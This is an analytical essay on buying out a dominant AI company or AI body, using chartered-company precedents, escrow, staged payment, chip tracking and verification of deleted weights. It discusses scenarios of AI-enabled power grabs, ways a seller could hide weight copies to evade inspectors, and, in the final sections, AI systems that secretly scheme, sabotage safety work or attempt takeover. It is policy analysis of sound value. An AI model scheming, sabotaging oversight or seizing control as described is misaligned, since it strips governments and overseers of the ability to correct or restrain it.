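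Governing could become a burden if investors stopped paying for it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) suggests running the companies' research like a national laboratory and their computing like a public utility. Owners facing large bills and no return would probably sell cheaply, as the East Africa company did. But a company that investors had abandoned would be unlikely to be dominant.

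A dominant body would more likely make money from AI and lose it on governing, for instance by inspecting other countries' data centres. But AI could also make governing less expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and that AI could automate much of their work. The British South Africa Company had to recruit and pay its police, whereas a body with automated enforcement would spend less on wages and have fewer people to keep loyal.

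Ordinary shareholders would probably take a good offer, but the people who control the votes might not. Schneier and Sanders recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted other companies with AI and claimed that their own laboratories would develop it in humanity's interest. Anyone who still believes that has a reason to refuse any price, because a sale would hand AI to someone they trust less. Schneier and Sanders think both laboratories have since given in to market incentives, and if they are right, a sale would be easier. The owners of a joint project would be governments that had joined mainly for security, which money might not replace.

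### Once they cannot

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company might escape control. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and gradually use it to gather power. They would need far fewer conspirators than a traditional coup, so there would be fewer people who might talk or refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes slower methods, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using a temporary lead to shape regulation.

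Forethought favours an international project as a check on American power, but outsiders could find such a project harder to restrain than a company or a single country. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, other countries might get access to a leading nation's models by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. These tactics would be less likely to work against a group of governments that together had more military power and controlled the whole chip supply chain.

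A body that nobody could remove would accept no less than the full value of ruling, and would have little use for money if it could take what it wanted. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a case in which people still have some leverage. They decide whether to produce a large surplus or only enough for themselves, and then a far stronger AI decides whether to trade or steal. Once the surplus exists, the AI gains most by stealing it. But people can threaten to produce no surplus, which gives the AI a reason to trade. The threat works only while the AI needs what people make, so it would not help against a body whose machines did nearly all the work.

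The body's leaders might still retire out of conscience or fear of one another, but then the money would not be the reason.

Governments might not notice when they lost the power to overrule such a body. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI study of how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before an AI system is trained, what it will be able to do. A government could go on negotiating for months after its threat to overrule the body had stopped working.

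### Why waiting could pay

In 1964 the British South Africa Company settled four hours before Zambian independence because it would have been in a weaker position the next day. An AI body might expect its position to strengthen if it waited, and so lack that reason to settle.

Suppose control is worth $1 trillion to an AI body today, and states have a 60 per cent chance of removing it without payment if it refuses to sell. It should accept any offer above $400 billion. Now suppose that if it survives the year, nobody will be able to remove it and control will be worth $2 trillion. The minimum it should accept today rises to $800 billion, ignoring interest. If the states aren't ready to act this year, refusing carries no risk and the minimum is $2 trillion.

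Governments would be like Fearon's declining state, with a reason to strike early. Pausing large training runs during the talks would remove much of what the body gains by waiting. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify such a pause because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

### Copies, staff and a way back

A seller could easily hide a spare copy of the model weights. Barnett says the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different chips, and a developer could extract one much more easily than an outsider could. He calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, so even a seller who had deleted every copy could not prove it.

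Inspectors have more ways to check hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing a data centre's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. It warns that protecting weights takes much stronger security than preventing chip theft, and that this security may be harder to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors must establish that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

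Control of the hardware would limit, but not eliminate, what a seller could do with a hidden copy. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The copy would gradually become obsolete if the buyer kept developing AI, but it would stay near the frontier if the buyer had bought the body out to halt AI development.

The seller could also use the payment to regain power. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at $500,000, so $15 billion would buy 480,000 of them. That is 1 per cent of a $1.5 trillion price, and nearly five times the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model, though buildings and power would cost extra. The Crown would have stopped the British South Africa Company from spending its £3.75 million on another police force. Whoever bought out an AI body would need similar control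 over chips. Scher and colleagues would allow nobody to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

Such limits would have to tighten over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A training run that needs 10²⁷ operations today would fall below that limit in a little over six years at the slower rate, and in less than two at the faster one.

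Much of the knowledge would stay with the staff, some of it unwritten, so a buyer would want them to keep working but not to leave together and start again. The Niger company made its departing staff leave the country, which few democracies would do to AI researchers. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers to check that they are not doing banned work, and Barnett thinks so few people could advance the frontier that recruiting them secretly would be difficult. Interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

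### How founders could write in a paid exit

States that set up or license an AI body could agree on its exit terms while they still had power over it. They could start by fixing a price formula at the founding, as Parliament did for the East India Company in 1833. This would avoid haggling in a crisis and, if the formula ignored the body's costs, would stop it from running them up to raise its price. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share uncertainty about the future. Founders who don't know which of them will gain most from AGI have more reason to accept a cap on what anyone can receive.

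The East India Company's shareholders had a steady income, so a fixed price could stay roughly fair for forty years. An AI body's value could change far more. If investors put in $100 billion and the formula repaid it with 8 per cent compound interest, they would receive about $216 billion after ten years. If the body were by then worth $5 trillion, they would give up more than 95 per cent of its value and would have a strong reason to break the agreement. Parliament could enforce its formula because it had authority over the company.

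If an AI body's authority had an **expiry date, with payment due the same day**, it would leave power by default, and nobody would have to prove misconduct first. Britain paid the British South Africa Company this way in 1923, but it had extended the company's charter in 1914, when most of the settlers' elected members still supported company rule. Countries that relied on an AI body's services might also extend its authority, and Barnett expects that restraining AI will mean giving up more as dependence on it grows.

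Someone must also be able to enforce the expiry date. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the joint project's data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the centres. The switches could also make an expiry date believable, though they would not affect copies of the AI running elsewhere.

**Money held by a third party** would help with the commitment problem. The seller would know that the money existed, and the buyer would not have to release it before the handover. The closest precedent is the East India Company's security fund, which depended on the British state surviving for forty years and keeping its promise. A modern fund could spread its assets across several countries so that no single government could seize them all. This would offer little protection if either the AI body or its successor controlled every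 country involved.

The buyer could also **pay in stages as inspectors verified the handover**, much as Hicks Beach promised to withhold the Niger company's money until officials had checked what it was keeping. Unlike the wharves those officials could see, a copied file can be hidden from inspectors, so the buyer would have to hold back enough money for long enough to make cheating unattractive.

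Let R be what the seller could gain by secretly rebuilding its position, d the chance that the buyer discovers this before the last payment, and H the amount held back. Suppose discovery stops the rebuilding and costs the seller H. An honest seller gets H, while a cheat gets (1 − d)(H + R) on average. Honesty pays at least as well if:

H ≥ R(1 − d) / d

| Chance of discovery (d) | Amount to hold back if rebuilding is worth $500 billion |
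|---|---|
| 90 per cent | About $56 billion |
| 50 per cent | $500 billion |
| 10 per cent | $4.5 trillion |

The buyer could hold back a small part of the price if inspection is good, but it might have to hold back more than the whole price if inspection is poor, in which case staged payment would not work.

Finally, the founders could **ban retained rights or limit how long they last**. A limit much shorter than the Niger company's 99 years could spare later governments a second purchase like those in Nigeria and the two Rhodesias. At 5 per cent interest, a right to a steady income for twenty years is worth about 38 per cent less to the seller than a permanent one.

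The companies could not turn a royalty on tin or copper back into a government, but an AI body that kept its models, chips or key patents might be able to regain its dominance. A safer settlement would leave it with only a source of income, such as bonds or a temporary royalty on systems that someone else ran. The buyer would probably have to offer more cash in return.

### If AI systems hold the power

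The seller might be an AI system instead of the people who own it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals to reveal this and stop sabotaging safety work. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* would have a human third party hold the contract, so that courts could enforce it even if AI systems had no legal rights. The AI would still have reason to doubt the offer, because it is in a very poor position to check what people tell it, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains. In an experiment described in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks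 it did not want to do, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to an Anthropic employee. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people could verify some evidence of bad intentions at once, but could usually confirm only later that an AI had kept a promise not to seize power. If AI improves very quickly, deals may soon go from being unnecessary to being too weak to prevent a takeover. Redwood Research's proposal is mainly for systems with almost no chance of taking over, because Redwood Research expects a powerful AI with ambitious goals to ignore the offer and try to take over.

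### The cases for and against

The best argument for a buyout is that it can discourage leaders from making themselves impossible to remove. Leaders who expect to lose everything when they step down have a reason to entrench themselves, as threatened rulers do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They have less to fear from leaving if a fortune is already waiting in a fund they trust. Even a very high price could be worth paying to avoid a war over data centres or a permanent unelected government. The chartered companies show that owners can accept the loss of political power when they keep their wealth.

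The best argument against a buyout is that it would work only while governments could still remove the AI body by other means. They could spend that time setting limits and tracking chips instead, and the prospect of a sale might tempt them to wait too long. The promise of a buyout could also make dominance more attractive. If the winner of an AI race could expect $1 trillion for stepping down, that would add up to $100 billion to the expected value of competing for a company with a 10 per cent chance of winning. The payment would also reward the people who had created the danger.

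The objection about timing is stronger, because nothing in the chartered companies' history suggests that money alone can remove a ruler nobody can overrule. Governments could still agree exit terms in advance, provided they also keep the means to enforce them. A formula that repaid only investors' original capital, with modest interest, would make the prize much smaller. But it would also give the founders less reason to leave willingly, so someone would still need the power to force them out.
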